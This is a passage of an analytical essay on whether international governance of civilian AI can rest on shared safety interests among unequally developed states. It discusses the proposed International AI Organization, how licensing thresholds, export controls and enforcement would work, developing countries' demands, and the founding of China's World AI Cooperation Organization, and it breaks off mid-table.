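# Can international governance of civilian AI rest on shared safety interests when countries differ in development?

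## What civilian AI is and how unequally it is spread

International governance of civilian AI means common rules that states agree on for artificial intelligence outside military and intelligence work. Such rules might require companies to test powerful systems for dangerous abilities before selling them, or governments to supervise the companies that build them. Every state has some reason to want these rules, because an AI system from one country can injure people in another. But states differ enormously in what they stand to gain or lose. Companies in two countries build almost all of the most capable systems. Most other states buy access or go without, and in some of the poorest, fewer than one in ten people of working age use AI. Can a shared wish to avoid harm sustain international rules among states this unequal?

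An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the program works through huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts these numbers as it goes. Training one of the strongest models takes a vast number of specialised chips, but running the finished model takes far fewer. As a result, only a few organisations can create such a model, though many more could use one if they obtained it.

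### Civilian AI and frontier AI

Civilian AI is all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed this definition in *International Governance of Civilian AI* and argued for separate rules for civilian and non-civilian AI.

A general-purpose AI model is harder to classify as civilian or military than a bus or a tank. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI by who builds it, but they also describe the distinction as one of application, and the two tests can give different answers. Suppose a company trains a model for sale to the public, and an army then buys access to it for planning operations. The same model is civilian if classified by its builder but military if classified by its use.

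Observing what a model does will not always show whether its use is civilian, either. A model asked to find weaknesses in software follows the same process whether a security firm wants to repair them or an attacker wants to exploit them. Trager and colleagues also cite a drug-design system that gained dangerous abilities after small changes.

If AI counts as civilian when civilians build it, nearly all of the best AI is civilian. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry alone and one from academia. (The list would not include secret military models.) Rules for civilian AI would therefore also cover some of the AI that armies use, even if the treaty never mentioned armies. Trager and colleagues welcome this because they expect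 civilian safety standards to influence the reliability of military systems too. A government that relies on AI for its military strength may be wary of such rules for the same reason.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, those able to pose serious risks to public safety. The term has no numerical threshold. Trager and colleagues apply it to models that are trained on broad data, useful across many kinds of task, and capable enough to endanger the public. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study from an international organisation based in Beijing, also sets no threshold of size or training computation. It uses the term for the most advanced AI at a given time, and it also includes specialised models, robots and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help).

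The difference between the two definitions matters because a model that led the world two years ago is no longer at the leading edge, but it can still give any dangerous help it could give then, and more people may well have a copy.

### Four gaps between states

"Development level" in AI covers at least four separate things: whether a country can build frontier models, whether it owns computing power, whether its people use AI, and whether its government can regulate it. A country can be far ahead on one and well behind on another.

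Building models is the AI activity most concentrated in two countries, the United States and China. American institutions produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese institutions 30, by Stanford HAI's count. South Korea had five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. "Notable" is a broader term than "frontier", and some of the 95 models would not concern a safety regulator. The count uses a list that the research group Epoch AI keeps by hand, choosing models that advance the state of the art, matter historically or attract many citations. A model counts for every country where one of its authors works.

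Training computation is a better guide to the frontier itself. The writer Dror Poleg used the same Epoch AI list, with data to August 2026, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. These are estimates because several leading American companies no longer disclose the details. The two countries are the leading AI states, meaning those whose firms build frontier AI. The gap between them is smaller in quality than in quantity. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the top American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

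Computing power is even more unequally spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Latecomers can't easily make their own chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

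According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A country may therefore host a large data centre but have limited say over what runs there if a foreign firm owns the chips.

For the same date, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading chips sold in recent years. This is probably too low, because it leaves out chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip, were smuggled in through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power China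 has. Because the range is so wide, any exact figure for China's share is uncertain.

AI use is spread differently across countries. Microsoft, which sells AI products, publishes quarterly estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code. It estimated that share at 18.8% worldwide for the second quarter of 2026, the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported in September 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North (roughly the wealthy industrial countries) and 16.2% in the Global South (which includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia).

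Microsoft describes this gap as widening, and in percentage points it is. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put first-quarter use at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South, a gap of 12.1 points that has since grown to 12.6. But people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in both quarters. Whether the South is "falling behind" depends on which measure one thinks matters, and two quarters of data are limited evidence of a trend.

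Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, an earlier edition of the same research, estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI (electricity, an internet connection, a computing device). In some of the least developed countries of Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, fewer than 10% of working-age people used AI. The gap widened sharply in countries with a yearly output below $20,000 per person. Even after Microsoft adjusted for income and internet access, use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text.

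Countries can use AI widely without building notable models. More than 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI, as do 64.3% in Singapore, yet neither country is among the sources of notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. The United States, which has most of the world's models and chips, ranked 21st at 33.0%, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). South Korea reached 40.6%. Countries in this middle group, which have growing AI industries, large markets or large data centres but no frontier models, are the emerging AI powers. They have some bargaining power, which the poorest states mostly lack.

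The ability to regulate is the hardest of the four to measure. The ideal measure would be the number of states with a public body able to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The closest available is an assessment by the World Internet Conference, which scored 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to August 2026. Most had reasonable formal institutions but did worse on technical safety and evaluation, verifying that companies comply, and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing safety incidents. The share was just as low for the capacity to control how AI systems operate in use.

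The assessment covers an eighth of the UN's members, and its organisers warn against reading it as a ranking or drawing conclusions about countries outside the sample. The other states are probably no better equipped on average, but the data cannot confirm this. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that the number of countries with a formal AI strategy kept growing, particularly among lower-income economies. Writing a strategy costs little compared with employing a team that can examine a frontier model, and the people with that expertise work mostly for a small number of private companies.

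### How harm crosses borders

In 2025, developers most often released notable models as online services run on their own computers, so a user in one country can use one against people in any other, for instance by writing fraudulent emails or propaganda. A trained model is also a digital file that a thief can copy exactly onto an ordinary storage device, and Trager and colleagues judge that a determined state is capable of stealing one. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to recall every copy. A model could help somebody design a biological or chemical agent in one place for release in another, or find the weak points in a foreign hospital's network. Accidents can also cross borders, since a fault in one online service can reach users in a hundred countries at once.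 Even a local disaster could have distant effects, much as the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned people against nuclear power far from the reactors. The World Internet Conference finds that crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

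### Three positions and where they part

Some proponents of international governance want to start with safety. They want states to agree on minimum standards, a short list of rules against shared dangers, and to leave all other AI policy to each state. Trager and colleagues would add an International AI Organization to check that each state regulates adequately. Others want the agreement to support development too, because they think poorer states will join and comply only if they also get technology, computing power, money or lighter obligations. A third group expects rivalry between the United States and China to determine the rules, which would go only as far as those two countries find compatible with competing against each other, regardless of what other states want.

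The demand for development already has an official forum in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly set it up so that governance would reflect "the priorities of all nations, not just the most technologically advanced", and its proposed themes include both safety and "bridging AI divides". The first two camps disagree about whether one should be a condition of the other, and putting both on the same agenda does not make it so.

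Much of the dispute is about facts. Governments and their publics may not fear the same things. If one country worries about fraud and another about losing control of AI, even a short list of shared concerns could be hard to write. It is also disputed how much safety depends on states that build no frontier AI. If these states can neither cause nor prevent the worst harms, the leading AI states could settle the rules between themselves and would have little reason to offer the others anything for signing. But if a stolen or published model is just as dangerous in a country that cannot regulate it, the leading states have good reason to offer that country something in return for its signature.

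The camps also disagree about what keeps a state in an agreement. It might be the threat of losing trade in AI products and chips, or of losing money and help. AI companies build most AI systems, so it matters whether they would press their governments for or against common rules. The United States and China would each have to accept limits on their own firms while suspecting the other of cheating. It is also not obvious that inequality makes cooperation harder, since a rich state with a great deal to lose might pay for everyone's protection by itself.

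## The case for building on shared safety interests

The fullest argument for starting with safety is still the 2023 paper in which Trager and eleven co-authors, from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO). They accept that states want different things from AI, but argue that one narrow set of rules could give each state something it wants.

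Leading AI states want safe AI and continued access to foreign markets. Other states also want safe AI, along with better access to the technology. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than adapt their products to every country. A common minimum standard gives importing countries some protection without requiring them to examine each product from scratch, and it lets exporting countries keep their customers.

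Countries also have a defensive reason to agree on a minimum standard. If one government relaxes its rules to give its companies an edge, others have a reason to follow, and all of them may end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. A government acting alone can't stop this, because strict rules at home only put its own companies at a disadvantage. A minimum standard for everyone limits how much any state can gain from lax rules.

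The proposal would limit common rules to threats to public safety, on the view that states' values and interests are closest there and that they would agree on little else. Europe, the United States and China already treat privacy differently, for example. It would add subjects such as algorithmic bias only once states agree on them. It starts with civilian AI because arms control is slow and often fails. Much of the case depends on governments fearing the same dangers, a premise the proposal states but doesn't test.

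### How the International AI Organization would work

The IAIO would first write standards for data centres, AI companies and national regulators, working with governments, academics and the companies that employ most of the experts.

It would then certify states, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Its assessors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them, but would normally leave inspecting companies to that regulator. One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that judges how well countries fight money laundering and publishes "grey" and "black" lists of the weak ones. The UN agencies for aviation and shipping also audit states.

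Judging a regulator takes more than reading its statutes. The World Internet Conference's study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, sorts countries into five tiers using public documents. On one of its measures, a country can earn the middle grade with a dedicated body and one supporting arrangement, and only the top grade depends on whether the country has acted on inspection recommendations. An IAIO that assessed countries this way could certify a regulator that does little in practice. FATF also assesses 11 practical outcomes, which is a better safeguard, but few people yet know what successful AI regulation looks like.

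A certificate would matter because participating states would refuse goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified state. If a carmaker designed its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country, participants would turn the car away, even if the car itself contained no AI. Customs officers would struggle to enforce this, because they could not tell from a finished brake which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to techniques for tracing digital files, which might work for a model sold as a product but seem much less useful for advice that a model gave an engineer.

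Participants could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states. They could borrow a rule from existing export-control groups for nuclear, chemical and missile technology, whose members agree not to make a sale that another member has refused. Certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because the United States could still refuse to sell them to a certified rival. A state could therefore meet every standard and gain less than it had hoped.

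The IAIO would do the technical work of monitoring companies for states without a capable regulator, while the home government would keep the power to punish them. This would spare a small country the cost of building an agency, keeping it up to date and protecting its data from hackers. It could also make the country's assurances more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared nuclear inspectors to lift inspectors, because people would have less confidence in a lift if only the building's owner had checked it. The IAIO would also lend experts to new regulators and might track who owns AI chips.

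### Why enforcement would become the default

Many international agreements fail when somebody has to punish a violator. A country that cuts off trade loses money, while everyone benefits from a safer world, so each country would prefer the others to act. Trager and colleagues would ease this free-rider problem by making enforcement a condition of certification. A member would have to write the import and export bans into its own law, and could lose its certificate if it kept trading with an uncertified state.

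Suppose ten states trade equally, each trading relationship is worth 1 to each side, and one state loses its certificate for breaking the rules. Under an ordinary agreement, each of the other nine loses 1 if it cuts off the violator and nothing if it keeps trading. Under the stricter IAIO rule, a state that keeps trading with the violator loses its trade with the eight remaining members, so it loses 8 by refusing to enforce the ban and only 1 by enforcing it. Nobody has to organise a punishment, because the bans are already law and a government would have to use political capital to lift them.

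The incentive to enforce the rules disappears if the violator's market is big enough. If that market is worth 8 to each of the other members, a member loses as much by enforcing the rules as by ignoring them. The United States and China are the most likely to have markets near that size. The paper acknowledges that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of exits. It also predicts that the stricter version will need more political will at the start than one that only asks members to pass the bans.

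The example also assumes that the IAIO would withdraw a certificate from a member that failed to enforce. That would be a political decision, perhaps against one of the organisation's most powerful members. Some of the free-rider problem would therefore move from trade ministries to the IAIO's board.

There is some evidence that pressure of this kind works. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That doesn't prove that money laundering fell, which they admit is hard to measure. They also cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims and that those with trade or finance enforcement were the most likely to succeed. An AI agreement without such enforcement could fail too.

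Conditional market access would put more pressure on some countries than on others. Import bans hurt countries that export AI or goods made with their own AI, so they give members strong leverage over emerging AI powers. The poorest states build no notable models and have little of this trade to lose. A ban on selling them chips and models would affect them, but most of their people don't yet use the technology they would lose. Their main reasons to join would be cheap help with regulation and whatever access to AI the agreement offered.

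### Which models and data centres would need a licence

Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system that every certified state might have to adopt. A company would need a licence to develop and release a frontier model, and would have to describe its data, training methods and hardware to the regulator beforehand. The company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Licensed data centres would account for their chips, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model. Their example thresholds are more than 10^24 operations (the total number of calculations in training) for a model and more than 1,000 data-centre chips for a data centre.

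The two figures fit together. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A thousand H100s would then reach the model threshold in about a month:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

Both thresholds are very low by 2026 standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released a few months before the paper, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the training threshold. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the threshold. The leading companies mostly don't disclose figures for their 2026 models, but the largest probably used hundreds of times the threshold or more. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, starts at 10^26 operations, 100 times the threshold. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into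 China would alone fill about 660 data centres of the threshold size.

Raising the thresholds would bring the rules back to the frontier, but it would not settle which models are dangerous. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which is about thirtyfold in three. This is partly because chips get cheaper and partly because better methods need fewer operations. A new model could therefore match the dangerous abilities of an older one while staying under a threshold that the older one exceeded.

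Trager and colleagues say regulators would have to adjust the threshold over time. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, prefers criteria based on real-world outcomes, arguing that technical rules would be out of date within months. Wagman once chaired FATF's risk group and knows this kind of assessment well. But many outcomes only become visible after a model's release, while a regulator can count operations beforehand.

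Checking the count is also difficult. The licensing plan assumes that a regulator could confirm that a company trained its model on the hardware it had declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools that international proposals depend on, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, are not yet good enough to confirm this. For now, regulators would probably have to rely on company records, site visits and reports from data centres.

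### Secrets, rival powers and trade law

An inspector who sees enough of a frontier model to judge its safety may also learn how to build one. Some tests need access to a model's internal workings and training environment. Staff could pass on what they learn about algorithms or training settings, and hackers could steal the records. Trager and colleagues believe that states have used the IAEA to pick up nuclear secrets. The risk of similar leaks is a major reason for certifying states instead of companies. National regulators would inspect the companies in their own countries, such as American officials inspecting American companies and Chinese officials inspecting Chinese ones, and would act as a "firewall" between the companies and the IAIO.

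Secrets could still leak while the IAIO is writing standards. If a company finds a training method that is ten times as efficient, the threshold should fall, but explaining why could reveal the method to competitors and hostile governments. The paper describes several measures that should help but probably won't solve the problem. Some tests, such as whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack, may need little secret knowledge. A regulator can also estimate efficiency from a model's training computation and test scores without seeing the algorithm. For more sensitive matters, the IAIO could follow the IAEA's handling of national intelligence, with non-disclosure agreements, few staff and private briefings for the director general. It could even consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining why.

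If the firewall stops any outsider from examining the leading American and Chinese companies, each government must also rely heavily on the other's regulator where it has most reason to be suspicious. The IAIO could read the law and question the officials, but it would find it much harder to discover that they had knowingly ignored a dangerous model.

Great-power rivalry is another difficulty. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all have nuclear weapons and would prefer that no one else get them, which makes the IAEA easier to run. Their interests in civil aviation are also fairly compatible. Their interests in AI diverge more, and some governments may see monitoring as a chance to look inside a rival's best companies.

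Trager and colleagues reply partly by pointing out that the IAIO need not belong to the UN. It could be an independent non-profit, like the body that manages internet domain names, or a partnership between governments and private organisations. Its board could reserve seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA's does for the most advanced nuclear states, and still include others. Trager and colleagues add that the great powers all want to avoid a global catastrophe and to stop smaller actors from threatening them with openly available models.

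The wish to keep dangerous models away from small actors is a firmer basis for cooperation than reserved seats, since even enemies can share it. Reserved seats might keep a leading state from withdrawing, but they can't give rivals shared aims. States outside the leading group may still suspect a cartel, because keeping models from small actors means restricting other people's access.

The bans may also conflict with trade law. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination between countries' products, but allow exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. They also favour technical rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply. A WTO panel might weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would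 probably pass if they did reduce the risks.

That seems plausible for a ban on an unsafe AI system. It is less convincing for a ban on a brake that passes every safety test but was designed using AI from an uncertified state. A country could ban the AI system alone, which would restrict trade much less than banning everything the system helped to make. The paper says only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to production methods, and it acknowledges a debate about whether existing trade law applies to AI.

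### Safety rules with some benefits attached

Even Trager and his co-authors base the regime on more than safety. They want the IAIO, or a separate organisation, to share safe AI technology internationally and give more people access to its benefits. They also want states without frontier AI to have seats on the board. In their plan, the shared interest in safety determines what the rules cover, while the threat to trade and the offer of help give states reasons to join and comply.

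The paper examines one inducement, trade bans, in detail and adds a legal appendix. For the other, technology sharing, it gives no budget, no list of technologies and no rule for deciding who qualifies. A poorer state considering the agreement would know fairly clearly what it could lose by staying out, but only vaguely what it would gain by joining.

Ho and colleagues put more emphasis on benefits in a paper that appeared shortly before the IAIO proposal and shared three authors with it. They divided the work of international governance among four possible institutions.

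| Institution | Main task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | FATF, IAEA and the UN aviation agency | Slow standard setting; persuading states to join |
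| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the Global Fund | Spread of dangerous technology; lack of skills and infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | The physics projects CERN and ITER | Access to companies' models; drawing experts away from those companies |

The Governance Organization resembles the IAIO. The Commission and the Safety Project would be easier for rival states to accept because neither would restrict anyone's AI industry, but for the same reason neither could stop a careless company or government. The Commission would also have less research to draw on than its climate counterpart. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent climate assessment using 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023.

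The Collaborative comes closest to a bargain over development. It could offer safe technology to states that agreed to regulate AI more strictly, an idea Ho and colleagues call speculative. They doubt that access alone would help poor societies much, since people also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology. A general-purpose model powerful enough to be worth offering may also be dangerous if misused.

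### Revisions and rival designs since 2023

The IAIO plan assumed that the leading states would soon regulate AI at home, probably through licences and legal liability. The United States still has no licensing law for frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how opinion shifted away from licensing after 2023, when OpenAI itself had called for it, and how the federal government came to oppose state rules on frontier AI. If the IAIO strictly required licensing for certification, the United States, which has the most frontier companies, would fail.

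Progress between states has been slow too. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the regime's structure within six months of a summit. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals for controlling computing power as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

*What should be internationalised in AI governance?*, a later paper by Trager and several of his co-authors from November 2024, is more selective about what needs international rules. It starts from the view that cooperation is costly and that many AI issues don't require it. It judges nine policy areas by four considerations: harm across borders, companies' ability to move to lax jurisdictions, differences in states' capacity to govern, and the need for national rules to work together. Oversight of companies that provide computing power is one area where it finds strong benefits.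 The third consideration makes unequal development a reason for common rules, since a danger may otherwise end up in the country least able to control it.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) goes further in separating safety from benefits. The memo proposes two tracks for the international summits that began in Britain in 2023. A core group of countries with advanced AI, joined by the leading companies, would discuss safety and governance, while a wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Members of the core group would choose the hosts and control the safety agenda. The memo's thirty listed authors include Trager and researchers based in China, though not all of them endorse every recommendation.

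This arrangement might produce faster agreement among the states whose companies build frontier AI. It also weakens other states' bargaining position, because a country confined to the second track can ask for access to AI but can't easily withhold consent to safety rules until it gets that access.

It is also unclear whether a new organisation is needed. PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards* reports on research from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Trager works. The study favours building on the safety and risk standards already used in aviation, energy and finance over creating an entirely new system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the IAIO as one option for setting standards and monitoring compliance, and predicts that existing standards bodies will continue their work regardless.

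Other proposals would certify AI products or companies rather than states. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited outside bodies certify AI systems, so that regulators in different countries can recognise each other's results. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic rules, and that private governance bodies can work across borders more easily than governments can. Either approach would spare a poor state the work of earning a certificate, but the state would still need a capable regulator if someone ran a dangerous model on its territory.

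The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic now also support functions similar to the IAIO's. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three want a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access, though they disagree about how much power the US government should have. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body led by the United States and working with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are binding, as FATF's are in practice.

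An American-led body would settle who leads by excluding China, at least at first. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could set up the IAIO and use their trade policies to draw in other states. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a broader coalition such as the G20 could make restraint last.

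The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to a club of democracies because the risks would cross its borders. It calls for a process in the UN General Assembly that gives the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Trager and colleagues themselves acknowledged that a club could act faster but would have less legitimacy among states outside it. Those states would face a trade penalty for rejecting rules they had no part in writing.

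## The case that development must be part of the bargain

Governments in poorer countries object that an agreement on safety alone would have them pay to control dangers that mostly start elsewhere, and might make the present ranking of countries permanent. They don't deny that AI is dangerous, but they want technology, help or a vote in return for signing.

To earn a certificate from a body like the IAIO, a country whose companies build no frontier models would have to pass a law, find people who understand frontier AI, and refuse AI products from uncertified sellers, including some that may be the cheapest available. Most of its protection would come from American and Chinese regulators controlling American and Chinese companies, and it would get that protection whether or not it signed.

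Suppose joining costs a poor country 10, its own compliance makes its people safer by 2, and membership protects trade worth 3. Joining then leaves it 5 worse off. A side payment of more than 5 would make joining worthwhile, and so would a tougher trade ban that raised its trade loss from staying out to more than 8. Either could get the country to join, but the ban would leave it bearing the cost, which the payment would shift to somebody richer.

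These figures are invented, and the 2 is the most doubtful. It also leaves out the safety that foreigners gain when the country complies. That gain may be larger, and it would give them a selfish reason to pay.

Whether an agreement would keep the leading countries ahead depends on how governments design it. A cap on the largest training runs would hold back American and Chinese companies first and give everyone else time to catch up. Licences could favour the leaders, because much of the cost of testing, security and paperwork is fixed. A $20 million compliance bill is 2% of a $1 billion training budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Export bans are even harder on latecomers, because companies that already own chips keep them.

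Leaders of developing countries have made versions of this case for several years. In Havana in September 2023, the G77, a bloc of 134 developing countries at the UN, rejected technological monopolies that hold back its members' development. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly a year later that AI was creating an "oligopoly of knowledge". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said in Paris in February 2025 that governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". Reducing risk is only one of five areas of action in the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, alongside using AI's benefits, building capabilities, attracting investment and cooperating.

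UN secretary-general António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) treat differences in countries' development, capacity to govern and priorities as obstacles to cooperation.

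Modi was talking about access and Guterres about who decides. A state could get one without the other, and each would require different concessions.

### Computing power, regulators and votes

Access to technology and computing power is the most expensive demand to meet. India approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI programme in 2024, and Brazil announced a plan worth about $4 billion over several years. Neither sum would fund a frontier AI company. In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global fund to build AI capacity across the whole developing world.

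A $3 billion fund would buy about 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips if none of the money went on skills or data, assuming each chip costs about $40,000 including its share of the building and network. That is about 4% of China's computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Newer chips are better value, but a fund of this size could still only help countries use and adapt AI, rather than help many of them build frontier models.

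Contributions to such a fund are voluntary, so rich governments could give nothing without breaking a promise. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's survey of UN work lists a report by the secretary-general on "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity building.

Chinese companies already provide a good deal of access by publishing open-weight models for free. The economist Alicia García Herrero points out in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, that this leaves the developers with no pricing power and little visible profit. In effect, these companies and their investors are subsidising foreign users. A poor country that builds its public services on free models should ask how long the subsidy will last.

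The United States mostly sells access to its AI. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying at the New Delhi summit, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The "stack" is everything from chips to finished applications. A buyer may get better technology this way, but must pay for it and still depends on the seller's government for permission.

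Help with regulation costs far less. Britain gave the team that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Few poor states could afford that, but they could share a team. Two hundred specialists at $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or under 2% of Guterres's target. Rich states have a clear interest in paying because they would be safer too, though recruiting the specialists may be harder than funding them.

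Giving other countries a vote on the rules costs almost nothing, but it would require the leading AI states to give up control. If every UN member had an equal vote, the United States and China would together have two of the 193 votes, and other governments could decide how much testing OpenAI or DeepSeek must do. Either country would probably leave rather than accept that. Requiring consensus would protect them, but it would also let any small state block a rule. Reserved seats, which Trager and his co-authors suggested, are a compromise that keeps the leading states in charge of most questions.

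Votes on the rules still matter to states that mainly want technology, because a donor can stop aid after an election and a seller can cut off a customer. A real say over the rules gives a state some protection against both, and against safety standards that exist mainly to keep its products out. Aid alone doesn't give it that protection. Laos, for instance, has an AI cooperation centre with China but no say in how China regulates its companies.

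### What the emerging AI powers want

India, Brazil, Indonesia and the Gulf states have enough money or customers to bargain with. They want protection from harmful systems, foreign investment in data centres, and the freedom to build competitors to the companies that invest, but these aims are hard to reconcile. A strict international licence would help with the first and could hinder the other two.

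Brazil is pursuing both AI regulation and a domestic AI industry. Its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would regulate AI according to risk, and the government is also funding a national AI industry. In July 2026 Brazil joined the new Chinese-led organisation described below. These policies are compatible because the organisation offers cooperation without requiring Brazil to weaken its own law.

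Indonesia also sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign, and Togo later sent its minister of digital transformation. The choice of minister is only a hint about motives, but these governments seem to have seen the organisation at least partly as a source of growth.

India did not sign, although it wants much the same things. It is China's rival, also claims to speak for the Global South, and hosted the world's AI summit in February 2026. India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that includes China and Russia. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* describes the group's AI programme, which combines voluntary support for members' investment projects with respect for sovereignty and a "balance between development and security". India can therefore pursue these aims with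 China without joining a new body based in Shanghai.

For the Gulf states, the most valuable concession is permission to buy American chips. Washington relaxed its chip controls for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a July 2026 headline listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. A state that can get advanced chips through a bilateral deal has little need for a fund or training programme, and it could lose by annoying its supplier. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia did not join the Chinese organisation, though Oman did.

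American policy also gives these states a reason to keep other options open. In the CEIAS collection, the researcher Veronika Blablová cites Washington's brief requirement of export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models and its reviews of frontier models before release. She suggests that China may look like the more predictable partner by comparison. Even governments that don't share China's politics may therefore want it as a second supplier.

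Basu, an Indian scholar of cyber diplomacy, finds the same hedging across the developing world. Many governments are open to China's emphasis on public order and the state but also see value in human-rights safeguards. They use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without adopting the whole programme. When Basu wrote in May 2026, they had not backed China's proposed new institutions. Dozens did within three months, though most of the G77 still has not.

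### The founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, along with a 13-point action plan on AI governance. The plan, published by Xinhua as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good". No country formally announced that it would join WAICO until the following summer (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

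Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the full list.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
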